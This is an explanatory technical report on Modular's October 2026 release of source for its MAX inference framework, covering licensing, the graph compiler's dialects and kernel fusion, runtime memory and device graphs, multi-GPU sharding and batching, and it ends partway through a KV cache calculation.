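# Modular's Release of the Full MAX Source Code

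## What MAX is and what Modular published in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the software company Modular published the source code of the remaining closed parts of MAX, its framework for building, compiling and serving AI models. MAX runs models on central processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators (chips that do heavy arithmetic in parallel) from several makers. The newly published parts are the graph compiler, the runtime and the hardware backends. Together they turn a model's description, which developers write in Python, into work that a particular chip can carry out. Anyone who wants MAX to run on a new chip has to understand these parts and add to them, but outsiders previously had them only as compiled binaries, which people can barely read.

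Modular's announcement, *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*, describes the release as the complete source code of MAX. This slightly overstates what was released, because some of the hardware support was still to come. In its summary of release 26.7, the version of MAX that came out with the announcement, Modular lists backends for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips and for CPUs, and promises the source for Google's TPU and Qualcomm's Dragonfly accelerators in the following months. Qualcomm has owned Modular since 29 July 2026, when it completed the purchase (Qualcomm, 2026).

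Modular published the new parts of the code under a new license, the MAX License. It lets people use and change those parts, and sell products that contain them, without paying Modular, but its conditions keep them from being open source. Many other parts of MAX, including the kernels, were already open source under the widely used Apache 2.0 license and remain so.

### From a request to an answer

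A trained language model is stored on disk as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a small configuration file that names the model's design. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a frequent example in Modular's documentation, has about eight billion weights. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it requires several layers of software between the user's question and the chip.

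Suppose a user types "Explain how neural networks work" into a chat page whose operator runs Llama with MAX. The request first reaches the serving layer, the software that receives users' requests and returns the model's output. According to Modular's *Model development overview*, this layer offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer can switch an application written for OpenAI's service to MAX with few changes. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from the model's vocabulary. The serving layer then batches the request with other users' requests. Batching saves time because the chip must read the model's weights from memory at every step, and one read can serve the whole batch.

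The next part is the model code, Python that specifies the model's operations and their order. Modular's *Model pipeline* explains that MAX reads the name of the design from the configuration file (here "LlamaForCausalLM") and looks it up in a registry that points to the matching code. If the registry has no entry for the design, loading fails before MAX downloads any weights. Much of the code serves more than one model. The component that prepares batches for Llama 3 also works for OLMo, Granite, Qwen 2 and Phi-3, whose designs are similar. A developer who adds a variant of a known design can inherit the existing code and override only what differs.

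When the model code runs, MAX records each operation as a node in a graph, with placeholders for the data, and does no arithmetic yet. Modular's *Graph overview* gives the example of one small neural network layer, recorded as three nodes in a row that multiply the input by a matrix of weights, add a second set of numbers, and replace every negative result with zero. The placeholders have a shape and a number format but no contents, so a developer cannot inspect intermediate values while building the graph. Modular concedes that this slows down experiments, and it offers a second, still experimental interface that returns results immediately.

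The graph compiler turns the graph into optimized code for a given processor. Because the graph covers the whole computation, the compiler can optimize across operations. In the three-node example, a naive program would write the product to memory, read it back for the addition, then write the sum and read it back for the last operation. Kernel fusion merges the three operations into one small program, so the intermediate results no longer go through memory. The compiler also plans which memory later steps can reuse and picks the version of each operation that suits the chip. PyTorch, a framework many researchers use, by default executes each operation as soon as the code reaches it. This is convenient for experimenting but leaves less room for such optimizations, although PyTorch also has an optional compiler.

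MAX compiles a model once, before serving the first request, and reuses the result for every later request. The compiler is built on MLIR, an open-source toolkit for building compilers, according to the abstract of LLVM's 2025 conference talk *Modular MAX's JIT Graph Compiler*.

Most of the arithmetic in the compiled code happens in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor. Modular writes MAX's kernels in Mojo, its own programming language, whose syntax resembles Python's. A kernel's speed depends heavily on details of the chip, such as how much fast memory sits beside the arithmetic units, so the library needs versions for different hardware. When Modular opened the library in 2025, the supported NVIDIA chips alone ranged from the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices, to the H100, a GPU for data centers.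 Developers can also register their own Mojo kernels without rebuilding the compiler, which is the main advantage over older compilers for AI models, according to the talk's abstract.

The runtime loads the compiled code, manages memory and starts the work on the processor. Both the runtime and the compiler depend on a hardware backend, which adapts them to one family of processors. NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, for example, have different instructions and different ways of reserving memory and launching a kernel.

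For each request in the batch, the model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler picks one token, the tokenizer turns it back into text, and the first piece of the answer can appear on the user's screen. Then the model runs again for the next token. MAX processes the entire prompt on the first pass and one new token on each later pass, reusing intermediate results from earlier passes, which it stores in the KV cache. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, so saving one millisecond per pass shortens the wait by about 0.3 seconds.

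Before October, outsiders could read the upper part of this path, the serving and model code, as well as the kernels, including how MAX multiplies two matrices on an H100. They could not read the compiler code that determines when to merge that multiplication with the addition after it, or the code an engineer would have to imitate to bring MAX to an unsupported chip.

### Why changing chips is expensive

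The kernels in AI software tend to depend on one maker's hardware. The standard example is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. CUDA consists of extensions to languages such as C++, a compiler and a large collection of libraries. NVIDIA's tools compile CUDA code only for NVIDIA's chips.

If a company's inference service relies on CUDA kernels and it wants to switch to a cheaper AMD chip, its engineers have to rewrite or translate those kernels, retune them because the old choices about memory suited the old chip, and check that the model still gives the same answers. If the company keeps some of its NVIDIA machines, as it probably will, it then has to maintain two versions for each new model. It pays for most of this work before the new chips have saved any money. Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, uses the industry's name for this situation, "CUDA lock-in".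 If ServeTheHome (2026) is right that NVIDIA's advantage lies in an entire stack for training and inference at scale, of which CUDA is one part, then the name is too narrow, and a rival with a good chip and a good substitute for CUDA would still lack the rest of the stack.

Chipmakers face extra work too. Chris Lattner, who co-founded Modular and is now a Qualcomm vice president, told an audience in September 2026 that every hardware team had needed to build its own software stack from scratch, as reported by 안 (2026), in *[스냅드래곤 서밋 2026] 퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대*. Dakkak (2026), in *The Modular Platform*, a set of slides by Modular's chief scientist, attributes the problem to old technologies at the bottom of the stack that work with one vendor's hardware and make every system above them more complex.

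Lattner and Dakkak both speak for Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA. Analysts at ABI Research give them some support, observing that most of Modular's competitors in inference, such as Fireworks AI and Baseten, run mainly on NVIDIA's stack and are only beginning to add AMD's chips. So companies can leave CUDA, or at least add other options, but even inference specialists have been slow to do it.

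MAX keeps one body of code above the hardware and confines the differences between chips to the kernels and backends. According to ABI Research, a single codebase supports NVIDIA, AMD, Arm and Apple processors. An operator who moves a supported model from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD one keeps the same model code and serving layer, and MAX recompiles the graph for the new chip. This design goes back at least to MAX 24.6, the first version with a GPU preview. Modular's release notes, *Mojo 24.6*, describe the stack as free of vendor-specific computation libraries, with kernels that need neither CUDA nor ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

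With MAX, Modular or the chip's maker still has to write a fast matrix multiplication for every new accelerator, but only once for all the models that use the operation. A company with its own CUDA kernels would have to port them to Mojo before it gained anything, and it would then depend on MAX, which a chipmaker owns.

The old license made that last worry more pressing because it restricted which devices people could use MAX on. At its ModCon conference in August 2026, Modular announced that it had dropped those restrictions and that MAX would become source available. NAND Research's *ModCon 2026* predicts that the change will matter most to organizations that had refused to build production systems on a platform with such restrictions.

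### What became public when, and under which license

Open source, strictly defined, means code under a license that meets the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria that the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. Roughly, such a license lets anyone use the code for any purpose, change it, and share the source with or without changes. Apache 2.0 meets the definition. Source available means that anyone can read the code, but the license need not grant all of those freedoms.

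The MAX License, as Modular describes it, lets people distribute what they build from MAX only as object code, the compiled form, unless they are publishing a modified copy of Modular's repository to contribute to a Modular project. This restriction falls short of open source, and Modular itself calls the parts of MAX under this license "source available."

| Date | What Modular published | License | Label |
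|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | Core of the Mojo standard library | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | Open source |
| 6 May 2025 | MAX kernels, full Mojo standard library, serving interfaces | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | Open source |
| During 2025, complete by 20 November | MAX models and the rest of the Python interface | Apache 2.0 | Open source |
| 18 August 2026 | Mojo compiler and toolchain | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | Open source |
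| 22 October 2026 | MAX graph compiler, runtime and hardware backends (NVIDIA, AMD, Apple silicon, CPUs) | MAX License | Source available |

Modular signaled early that it would open only part of MAX. When it first released MAX, it promised in *MAX is here! What does that mean for Mojo?* to release the Mojo standard library under Apache 2.0 and, more vaguely, "components of MAX" at some later time. It released the library, the ready-made code that comes with the language, within weeks. Modular adjusted the license so that people could combine Mojo with software under GPL2, the Linux kernel's license, according to SiliconANGLE's *Modular open-sources its Mojo AI programming language’s core components* (2024). The compiler, which is needed to run any Mojo program, stayed closed for more than two years after that.

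The largest step for MAX itself came with release 25.3, which Modular dates to 6 May 2025 and describes as more than 450,000 lines of code. The Python side opened in stages over the same year. *Open-sourcing all of the MAX Python API* lists the models, the interface for building graphs and the serving code as the earlier pieces, and adds the remaining modules, including those that control devices and start the engine. Modular (2025) then described the entire Python interface as open source in its release of 20 November. Developers write code against that interface, but the compiler and runtime behind it stayed closed for another eleven months.

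Modular open-sourced the Mojo compiler first, a week after the language reached version 1.0. Even then, developers who wanted to customize MAX kernels or models still needed a prebuilt Mojo compiler from Modular, according to the company's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*. Press coverage that month sometimes confused the two products. ServeTheHome wrote that Modular was open-sourcing its platform, but the company had opened Mojo and had only promised to make the rest of MAX source available.

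Both licenses now apply within MAX, so a developer has to check the license file or header that accompanies each component. Where a component is under Apache 2.0, that license takes precedence, and the MAX License does not limit the rights it grants. An engineer who improves a MAX matrix-multiplication kernel may therefore publish the new source anywhere, including in a competing product. If she improves how the graph compiler fuses that kernel with adjacent ones, she may ship the compiled result but may publish the source only in a copy of Modular's repository made for contributing.

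## How the graph compiler turns a model into machine code

The graph compiler takes the graph that the Python model code has recorded and a package of kernels written in Mojo. It outputs a file containing the compiled kernels and the order in which to run them. Boulala (2025) explained the steps in between on Modular's behalf in *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler*, a talk at the October 2025 LLVM Developers' Meeting. Modular published the code a year later, so details such as the number of built-in operations may have changed since the talk.

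The graph compiler is built on MLIR, a toolkit that lets a compiler describe one program at several levels of detail. Each level has its own set of operations and types, called a dialect. One dialect may have a single operation for multiplying two matrices, while another has operations for reserving memory and starting a kernel. The compiler makes each improvement at the level where it is easiest to make, then rewrites the program in the next, more detailed dialect, a step called "lowering". MAX lowers a model through four dialects before it writes the file.

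| Stage | What the program consists of | Main work at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed Modular Operators (RMO) | Operations in a form convenient for people | Turning requirements on shapes into checks |
| Modular Operators (MO) | A small set of basic operations with strict rules on shapes | Working out shapes, computing constants in advance |
| Modular Graph Generators (MOGG) | Kernels with neighboring operations attached | Fusion |
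| Modular Glue Primitives (MGP) | Kernel calls, memory reservations and other steps for the runtime | Planning memory, moving one-time work out of the repeated part |
| Modular Executable Format (MEF) | The finished file, which is no longer MLIR | |

A Modular employee gives the same order in the forum thread *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect* and adds that the code that works with MLIR is written in C++.

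### From Python to a checked graph

The small layer described earlier has three nodes: a matrix multiplication, the addition of a bias, and a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. To build it, a developer creates a graph in Python, declares the shape and number format of each input, and applies the operations one by one.

PyTorch's optional compiler, torch.compile, instead tries to extract the graph from ordinary Python code, a difference that a Modular employee stresses in the forum thread *MAX 26.1*. The difference matters when the code does something that a graph cannot represent, such as printing a value in the middle of the model. PyTorch's compiler then ends the graph, Python runs that line, and the compiler starts a new graph after it. The compiler cannot optimize across such a graph break. *GraphMend* (2025) presents a tool that rewrites source code to avoid graph breaks.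 The tool removed 107 of the 147 breaks in 27 models, which were chosen because they had breaks. After warm-up, the repaired models ran at most 1.39 times as fast as before, but their first pass was five times as fast on average, so the breaks had mostly slowed the first pass.

An explicitly built MAX graph has no such breaks, because the developer must write the model in MAX's interface beforehand, using special graph operations for any loop or condition that depends on the data.

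The compiler then checks that the shapes of each operation's inputs are compatible. For example, a matrix with K columns can only multiply a matrix with K rows. Boulala's example graph uses names (M, N and K) instead of numbers for all three lengths, so one compiled model accepts inputs of many sizes, as long as the lengths that must match do. In the RMO dialect, the compiler turns each of these requirements into a check that runs with the model. Once it has worked out the shapes throughout the graph, it can usually prove that the checks will always succeed, and it deletes them. Any checks it can't prove will succeed stay in the compiled program.

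The lower-level MO dialect is much stricter, which makes it easy to optimize but, as the Modular employee concedes, hard for people to read. In Boulala's example, the bias is a single number, which a Python programmer would add directly to the product. MO requires a separate step to expand the bias to the product's shape first, so the graph has four nodes instead of three. The dialect had only 135 operations at the time of the talk. A small set makes the compiler easier to write because each optimization has fewer cases to cover.

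Until recently, MAX silently converted the two inputs of a matrix multiplication to a common number format if their formats differed. According to Modular's *MAX nightly* (2026), the notes for the late-October test version, MAX now reports an error in this case unless the developer specifies the result's format. A silent conversion can slow a model down or reduce its precision, and these problems are much harder to trace than an error reported when the graph is built.

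### Matching operations to kernels

At this point the matrix multiplication is only a name in the graph, `mo.matmul`. The code that performs it is in the open-source kernel library. The line `@compiler.register("mo.matmul")`, directly above the kernel's Mojo code, links that code to the name.

The graph compiler gets the rest from the kernel's signature, the part of the code that lists its inputs, outputs and settings. It can do this because Mojo and the graph compiler are both built on MLIR (Modular, 2025). The Mojo compiler translates a kernel into its own MLIR dialect, and the graph compiler reads from that translation which operation the kernel implements, which arguments are inputs and which are outputs, whether the kernel allows fusion, and what kind of kernel it is. An elementwise kernel, such as addition or ReLU, processes each number separately, while a view kernel only changes how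 later steps read the data.

The graph compiler does not analyze the kernel's internals. For multiplication, it uses the fact that the kernel takes two matrices, returns one and accepts extra work on its output, but not how the kernel divides the matrices among the processor's cores. The addition kernel has almost no internal detail, since its working part is the single line `return lhs + rhs`.

One registered kernel can hold code for many chips. The Mojo source contains conditions that check, for example, whether the target is a CPU or an NVIDIA GPU, and which generation of GPU it is. The graph compiler passes the target to the Mojo compiler, which resolves these conditions during compilation and keeps only the code for that target. Shapes already available to the graph compiler can narrow the code in the same way. In the thread *MAX 26.1*, the Modular employee writes that, as far as they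 know, MAX does not search for the fastest settings during compilation. Modular does that search in advance, on particular chips and shapes, and writes the results into the kernels. This shortens compilation, but a chip or shape that Modular never tuned for may get mediocre settings.

### Fusing one layer

A fused kernel can save time by keeping intermediate values in registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units. Batra explains this in *Kernel Fusion in MLX* (2026), a tutorial on Apple's machine learning framework.

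Suppose the layer's output has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. It takes up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 33.6 MB. Without fusion, the multiplication writes the product to memory, the addition reads the product and writes the sum, and the ReLU reads the sum and writes the result. That makes five passes over 33.6 MB. With fusion, the kernel adds the bias and applies the ReLU before it writes anything, so it makes only one pass and avoids moving about 134 MB. NVIDIA's H100 has a maximum memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, so this saves about 40 microseconds.

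How much that matters depends on how long the multiplication takes. If the input and the weights are also 4,096 by 4,096, the multiplication needs about 137 billion additions and multiplications, which take an H100 at least 140 microseconds at its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, fusion would remove a little over a fifth of the layer's time. The saving in memory traffic may be smaller, because the H100 has 50 MB of cache, and part of the product may still be there when the addition starts.

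When a model generates an answer for a single user, it processes one new token at a time, so the output has one row instead of 4,096 and takes up 8 KB. Avoiding four passes over 8 KB saves only about ten nanoseconds. Fusion still helps because starting a GPU kernel typically takes a few microseconds, and the fused layer starts one kernel instead of three. AMD's *Deep learning compilation with MIGraphX* (2025), which covers the company's own graph compiler, also lists lower launch overhead among the benefits of fusion.

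MAX fuses the layer without rewriting the multiplication kernel. The kernel's output has a special type. Whenever the kernel has a few results ready to store, it calls a small function that the graph compiler supplies. If there is nothing to fuse, that function just stores the values. For this layer, it loads the bias, adds it, applies the ReLU and stores the result. The kernel's author doesn't need to know about biases or ReLUs, and the same kernel works with any chain of elementwise operations that follows it.

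Boulala calls this epilogue fusion. Prologue fusion does the same for operations on the input, which the kernel applies as it reads its data. View fusion removes steps that only rearrange data and instead changes how the kernel moves through memory. For the stretched bias from the MO dialect, the fused kernel reads the one original number repeatedly instead of creating a stretched copy. Storing that copy would mean writing another 33.6 MB and reading it back.

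The outputs of fused and unfused versions of a model may differ in the last digits, because an unfused layer rounds to 16 bits after each step, while a fused one can round once at the end. Modular promises only roughly the same behavior in compiled mode and immediate mode, which may fuse operations differently.

### Generating code when the model loads

Modular ships the kernels partly compiled, and the graph compiler uses the Mojo compiler to finish turning them into machine code when someone loads a model. For the example layer, the graph compiler generates a short piece of Mojo that defines the small function with the bias and the ReLU and passes it to the multiplication kernel. Developers can read, debug and change this Mojo. In October 2025 this way of generating code was still incomplete, and Boulala listed better readability among the plans.

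The Mojo compiler lowers this code further and hands it to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components that can produce instructions for many processors. *Mojo GPU Compilation* (Chen and Dakkak, 2025), a Modular poster from the same conference, states that the compiler saves time by compiling several kernels together in one MLIR module and then splitting them up for LLVM. It also states that, for GPUs, Mojo produces the executable without the chipmaker's toolkits or libraries.

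In the MGP dialect, the graph compiler also plans everything around the kernels. The program has a setup part, which receives the weights and the device, and an execution part, which receives the user's data. The compiler decides which steps can share memory and moves any work that gives the same result on every run out of the execution part. Python has the same division, where one call compiles the graph, another initializes the model, and a third executes it as often as needed.

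The talk's title calls the compiler JIT ("just in time"), while Modular (2026) advertises "ahead-of-time graph compilation" in its announcement of release 26.1. The two descriptions are compatible because compilation happens once the chip is known but before the model handles its first input.

### Why Modular puts kernels first

Compilers for AI models traditionally support a fixed set of operations, with each one's meaning, shape rules, and code generation built into the compiler. When researchers invent an operation outside the set, they can try to compose it from existing ones, which is often slow, or add it to the compiler, which means changing and rebuilding a large program in an unfamiliar language. Boulala argues that no finite set of operations or special-purpose language can reliably meet the needs of AI software, because those needs change too quickly.

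The talk places compilers on a line between two extremes, which Boulala admits is a simplification. At one end, experts write every kernel by hand. These kernels reach the full speed of the hardware, compile quickly and behave predictably, but experts can never write enough of them. At the other end, the compiler generates all the code from a high-level description. This covers far more models, but the code is slower, compile times are sometimes long, and developers have to debug generated code when something goes wrong. At Modular, people write the kernels and the compiler connects and fuses them, which the LLVM conference abstract calls a "kernel-first" approach.

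MAX also has a fixed set of operations, the 135 in the MO dialect, but one of them is a generic placeholder named "mo.custom". A developer who needs a new operation writes the kernel in Mojo, registers it under a name they choose and packages it. The Python code then loads the package and uses the name in a graph, and the graph compiler inserts the placeholder with that name attached. The compiler doesn't need to be rebuilt, because it compiles the new kernel along with the others when the model loads. A second placeholder lets developers add new types of data in the same way.

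Fusion depends on an operation's signature, not its meaning, so a custom kernel can fuse with its neighbors exactly as a built-in one can. According to *MAX 26.1*, the Mojo code for custom and built-in kernels looks the same, and the main difference is where it is stored. However, the compiler cannot determine what a custom operation computes, so it cannot apply optimizations that depend on the operation's meaning, such as removing a redundant second ReLU directly after the first. Custom operations also depend on interfaces that Modular sometimes changes, so developers have to update them.

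XLA, which was developed alongside Google's TensorFlow framework, and Inductor, the code generator in torch.compile, both leave more to the compiler than MAX does. Inductor writes many of its GPU kernels itself, in a language called Triton. In the thread on dialects, the Modular employee places MAX between Inductor and XLA because it produces new kernels by fusion but "does not go as far as XLA". On IBM's Spyre accelerator, for example, Inductor decides how to split each kernel's work among the cores and what to keep in fast on-chip memory (Simpson, 2026, *From KTIR to SpyreCode*). In MAX, whoever writes the Mojo kernel makes these decisions. However, unlike MAX, Inductor does not by default merge matrix multiplications with the elementwise operations that follow, although a slower compilation mode allows it (*Inductor Fusion Heuristics*). In the worked example, running the bias and the ReLU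 together in a separate kernel would take three passes over the output, compared with five without any fusion and one in MAX.

### Where compilation fails or takes too long

Some lengths are unknown when MAX compiles a model. The weights have fixed shapes, but prompts differ in length and the number of requests in a batch changes constantly. Named lengths let one compiled model handle all these sizes correctly, but speed remains a problem because the compiler can't optimize a kernel for 4,096 rows if that kernel has to handle any number. The dimensions appear as unknown in the Mojo code that Boulala shows for the example layer. The kernel's author therefore has to write code that chooses a good method while the model runs.

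Compilation can take minutes, and Modular acknowledged in January 2026 that it was still working on compile times. With release 26.5, MAX began to compile the image and language parts of a model in parallel, which cut the time to compile and load Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small model, from 614 seconds to 428, according to Modular's *MAX v26.5*. A wait of seven minutes matters a great deal to an operator who adds machines when traffic rises, or to a developer who wants to test a small change, though it hardly matters to an operator who starts a server once a month. OpenNET's *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026) reports that the Mojo compiler has also become faster and now compiles the package of neural network kernels in 61 seconds instead of 98.

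MAX caches whole compiled models and intermediate results from the graph compiler and the Mojo compiler, so a second start can skip most of the work. The release notice *MAX Nightly 26.5.0.dev2026071500* (2026) reports that the cache had been checking the two main kernel packages for changes but not the packages they import. A developer who edited a matrix multiplication in one of those imported packages and reran a speed test could unknowingly measure the old version again. Modular fixed this in July 2026, so kernel comparisons made before then deserve some suspicion unless the developer cleared the cache by hand.

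For experiments, developers can use the mode that returns results immediately instead of compiling the whole model. Modular recommends against this mode in production because MAX then builds and runs many small graphs, each with its own overhead.

A badly registered kernel is a problem peculiar to the kernel-first design. The compiler relies on the kernel's signature, so if an author puts an argument in the wrong place, the compiler may generate code that does not fit the kernel. The error used to appear in the generated code, which the author had never seen. The October test version checks custom kernels as soon as it loads their package, and its error message gives the file, line and column in the author's Mojo code. A missing kernel is harder to deal with. If nobody has written a matrix multiplication kernel for a chip, compilation stops with an error rather than falling back on a slow,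 general version. Developers can supply a fallback or, on NVIDIA chips, call NVIDIA's library. The Modular employee in *MAX 26.1* said Modular had not got round to writing general fallbacks and would welcome contributions.

Many operations cannot fuse in the way the example layer does. A ReLU needs only one number from the matrix product at a time, but a second matrix multiplication needs a whole row of the first one's output for every number it computes. RMSNorm, a step in most language models, also needs a whole row, because it divides each number by a kind of average over that row. And if another part of the model also uses the product from before the ReLU, the kernel still has to write that product to memory.

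In such cases Modular has to write a special kernel and a compiler rule that detects where to use it. MAX has one for RMSNorm followed by RoPE, the step that encodes each token's position in the text. Until release 26.5, the compiler missed this pair if RMSNorm temporarily switched to a more precise number format, as it often does. These rules are fragile because a small difference in how a developer writes a model can prevent a match. The model then runs correctly but more slowly, without any error message. Boulala's plans included more kinds of fusion and "megakernels", which merge far larger parts of a model into one kernel.

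### What the published source adds

Outsiders could change some of this pipeline before October 2026, but for a long time they could not run MAX models with their modified kernels. In mid-2025 they could edit and test the open-source kernels, but the graph compiler ignored rebuilt kernel libraries, according to a reply in the forum thread *Importing MAX kernels from source*. Modular opened the rest of the Python interface that November, and *All MAX API tests can now be run via Bazel* reported that tests picked up local changes to the Python code but still not to the kernels. Modular had removed this limitation by February 2026, when a forum notice announced that MAX models could use customized kernels.

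Before this release, the graph compiler was closed source. MAX could print the graph as it stood before lowering, but Modular's tools for following the later steps were largely internal. If a model ran slowly, a developer could tell from measurements that two operations had not fused but had to guess why. Now that the graph compiler is source available, they can read the rule that failed to match.

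Developers can also change the compiler. Suppose a team has written a fast kernel for a pair of steps that the compiler does not fuse. With the closed compiler, the team could register the kernel as a custom operation and call it by name in each model's code. With the source, the team can add a rule that finds the pair in every model and replaces it, which is how Modular handles RMSNorm and RoPE. It can also change how the compiler plans memory, or add a custom operation to the MO dialect, with rules the compiler can use to analyze what the operation computes. All of these changes require working in C++ and rebuilding the compiler, which custom operations were meant to avoid.

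## How the runtime and serving layer execute the compiled model

The runtime loads the file that the graph compiler wrote and runs it on one or more devices. In MAX's Python interface, a `CompiledModel` holds the file's contents, while a `Model` is ready to execute. According to *MAX v26.4*, Modular's notes for the release that introduced `CompiledModel`, a developer can save the file without the target device attached, so one machine can compile a model that another will run.

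The runtime runs a health check when it opens an NVIDIA or AMD GPU. The server records how long each startup phase takes, including compilation and initialization, which helps an operator tell whether the compiler or the runtime is causing a slow start.

### Device memory

The runtime's allocator divides a GPU's memory among the weights, the intermediate results and the KV cache. As the program reserves and releases memory, the free space can break into scattered pieces. If 10 GB is free but the largest piece is 1 GB, a request for 2 GB fails. In release 26.5, Modular gave NVIDIA GPUs a new default allocator that prevents such failures. It uses virtual memory to give scattered pieces of physical memory consecutive addresses, so a kernel can treat them as one block. On AMD's MI300 series, operators have to switch this allocator on.

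Memory released by one computation may still contain old data when another computation receives it. A faulty kernel that reads a buffer before writing to it may therefore produce results that depend on what ran earlier, possibly for another user. Such errors are hard to reproduce. Modular's *MAX v26.3* describes a debugging mode that fills new buffers with a recognizable pattern and stops the program if a kernel loads that pattern.

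### Queues and synchronization

The CPU places kernels and memory copies in a queue, which CUDA programmers call a stream, and the GPU runs them in order. Meanwhile, the CPU can prepare more work instead of waiting for each kernel to finish. To keep the CPU from reading a result too early, the runtime provides a call that makes it wait until the queue is empty.

A program can coordinate two queues without stopping the CPU by recording an event, which marks a point in one queue, and making the other queue wait until the first reaches that point. MAX uses a second queue for some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Since release 26.5, MAX can run the shared expert on the second queue while the selected experts run on the main one.

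Developers are having to handle more of this coordination themselves. In the late-October test version, Modular removed an automatic synchronization that happened when a program moved a buffer to another queue on the same device, so the program now has to supply an event. Automatic synchronization is safer, but it can leave the GPU idle. If a developer gets the manual version wrong, the second queue may read half-finished data, or the allocator may reuse a buffer that a kernel still needs.

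### Recording a pass and replaying it

Launching kernels one by one can take longer than running them. Suppose a model needs 1,000 kernel launches per pass and the CPU spends 5 microseconds on each. The launches then take 5 milliseconds per generated token, or 1.5 seconds for a 300-token answer.

Part of this time may overlap with the GPU's work, because the GPU can execute earlier kernels while the CPU queues later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has about 16 GB of weights in a 16-bit format, and an H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read them, so in this example the CPU and the GPU would take about the same time. If eight H100s shared the model, each would read its part in 0.6 milliseconds but would still need about as many launches, plus some for exchanging results. The GPUs would then spend most of each pass waiting for the CPU.

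Device graph capture avoids most of this work. The runtime records a sequence of operations once, then submits the whole sequence with a single call. This recording is separate from the model graph that the compiler optimizes. It can contain kernel launches, memory copies and operations that fill memory with a value, according to Modular's *device_graph*. Replaying the recording has less overhead because the driver has already compiled and prepared the sequence, according to Modular's *DeviceGraph*.

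NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs* describes two ways to build the recording in NVIDIA's version of the technique. A program can add each operation explicitly and list the operations that must run before it, or it can place "begin capture" and "end capture" calls around existing code. MAX's Mojo interface has a builder that works the first way.

A replay repeats exactly what the runtime recorded, which causes problems when something changes between passes. If a kernel received 500 as the current text length during recording, it will receive 500 again on the next pass, when the correct length is 501. The usual solution is to give the kernel a memory address and update the number stored there before each replay. NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns* lists three other problems: buffers that move to new addresses, inputs that change shape, and decisions that require the CPU to check a value on the GPU. Code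 that developers cannot adapt has to stay outside the recording.

Device graphs work well for generating answers because each pass adds one token per request, so the shapes depend mainly on the number of requests. Prompts vary much more in length. MAX therefore turns on graph capture automatically for many text models, including DeepSeek V3 and several versions of Qwen, but not for servers that only process prompts. Image models have to run without graph capture.

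Sometimes the GPU needs data from the CPU in the middle of a recorded pass. For example, if a user requests valid JSON, the CPU may have to work out which tokens the format permits next. Release 26.4 added an eight-byte flag in memory that both processors can access. The GPU can run most of the recorded pass while the CPU prepares the data, then pause until the CPU changes the flag. When introduced, this feature worked only with CUDA.

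Device graphs work only on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and a program that tries to create one for an Apple GPU or a CPU gets an error. On Apple GPUs, MAX instead groups consecutive launches into a shared command buffer, which also reduces the overhead of each launch. The recordings occupy working memory on the device until the program releases them.

### Several devices

Large models do not fit on one GPU, and smaller ones may run faster on several. The experimental sharding module in release 26.3 lets a developer distribute a model with one compile call. It describes each tensor (an array of numbers) as replicated, sharded or partial. A replicated tensor has a full copy on every device, while a sharded tensor has a different piece on each. For a partial tensor, every device holds a full-size array, and the true result is the sum of these arrays.

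Two matrix multiplications in a row can be split across two GPUs. If each GPU has half the columns of the first weight matrix, it produces half the columns of the output, which is now sharded. Each GPU can multiply its half by the matching rows of the second weight matrix without any communication. The GPUs must then add their partial results before the model continues, using an operation called an all-reduce, which gives every GPU the total.

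An all-reduce needs memory for the data in transit. Modular's example is Kimi K2.5 with up to 16,384 tokens in a batch and 20,480 numbers of 16 bits for each token:

16,384 × 20,480 × 2 bytes = 640 MiB

The old default buffer had room for only 512 MiB of such data, so Modular doubled this space in release 26.4. Every model that runs on more than one GPU now uses about 512 MiB more memory on each GPU, even if the model never needs the extra space.

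The runtime also has to launch work on all devices promptly. GPUs in an all-reduce wait for one another, so one late launch delays the whole group. MAX can record one device graph per GPU and replay them together, and since release 26.3 it can launch them in parallel.

### Batching

The serving layer decides which requests the runtime processes on each pass. A simple server finishes one batch before starting another. If a batch of four requests produces answers of 20, 50, 100 and 300 tokens, it occupies four slots for 300 passes. Those slots could produce 1,200 tokens, but the answers use only 470. With continuous batching, the server removes each request when it is finished and gives its slot to a new one before the next pass.

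MAX distinguishes between passes that process prompts and passes that generate tokens. A very long prompt could delay responses to other users, so the server can split it into chunks. Each chunk has the overhead of a full pass, which makes very small chunks wasteful, so release 26.5 added an option to set a minimum chunk size.

For many text models, MAX also overlaps the CPU's scheduling work with the GPU's computation. At the time of release 26.4, this did not work for requests for the probabilities of generated tokens. The server rejects such requests by default, though an operator can configure it to answer them without the probabilities. Operators should probably set a limit on the queue of waiting requests, because it has none by default and can keep growing during a surge in traffic, making users wait longer and longer.

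### The KV cache

The intermediate results in the KV cache are a key and a value for each earlier token at every layer. The key determines how relevant that token is to the current one, and the value contains the information to pass on. Modular says its serving layer and three rivals, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, are all built on increasingly sophisticated management of this cache.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that store a key and a value of 128 numbers. With 16-bit numbers, one token takes up

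2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

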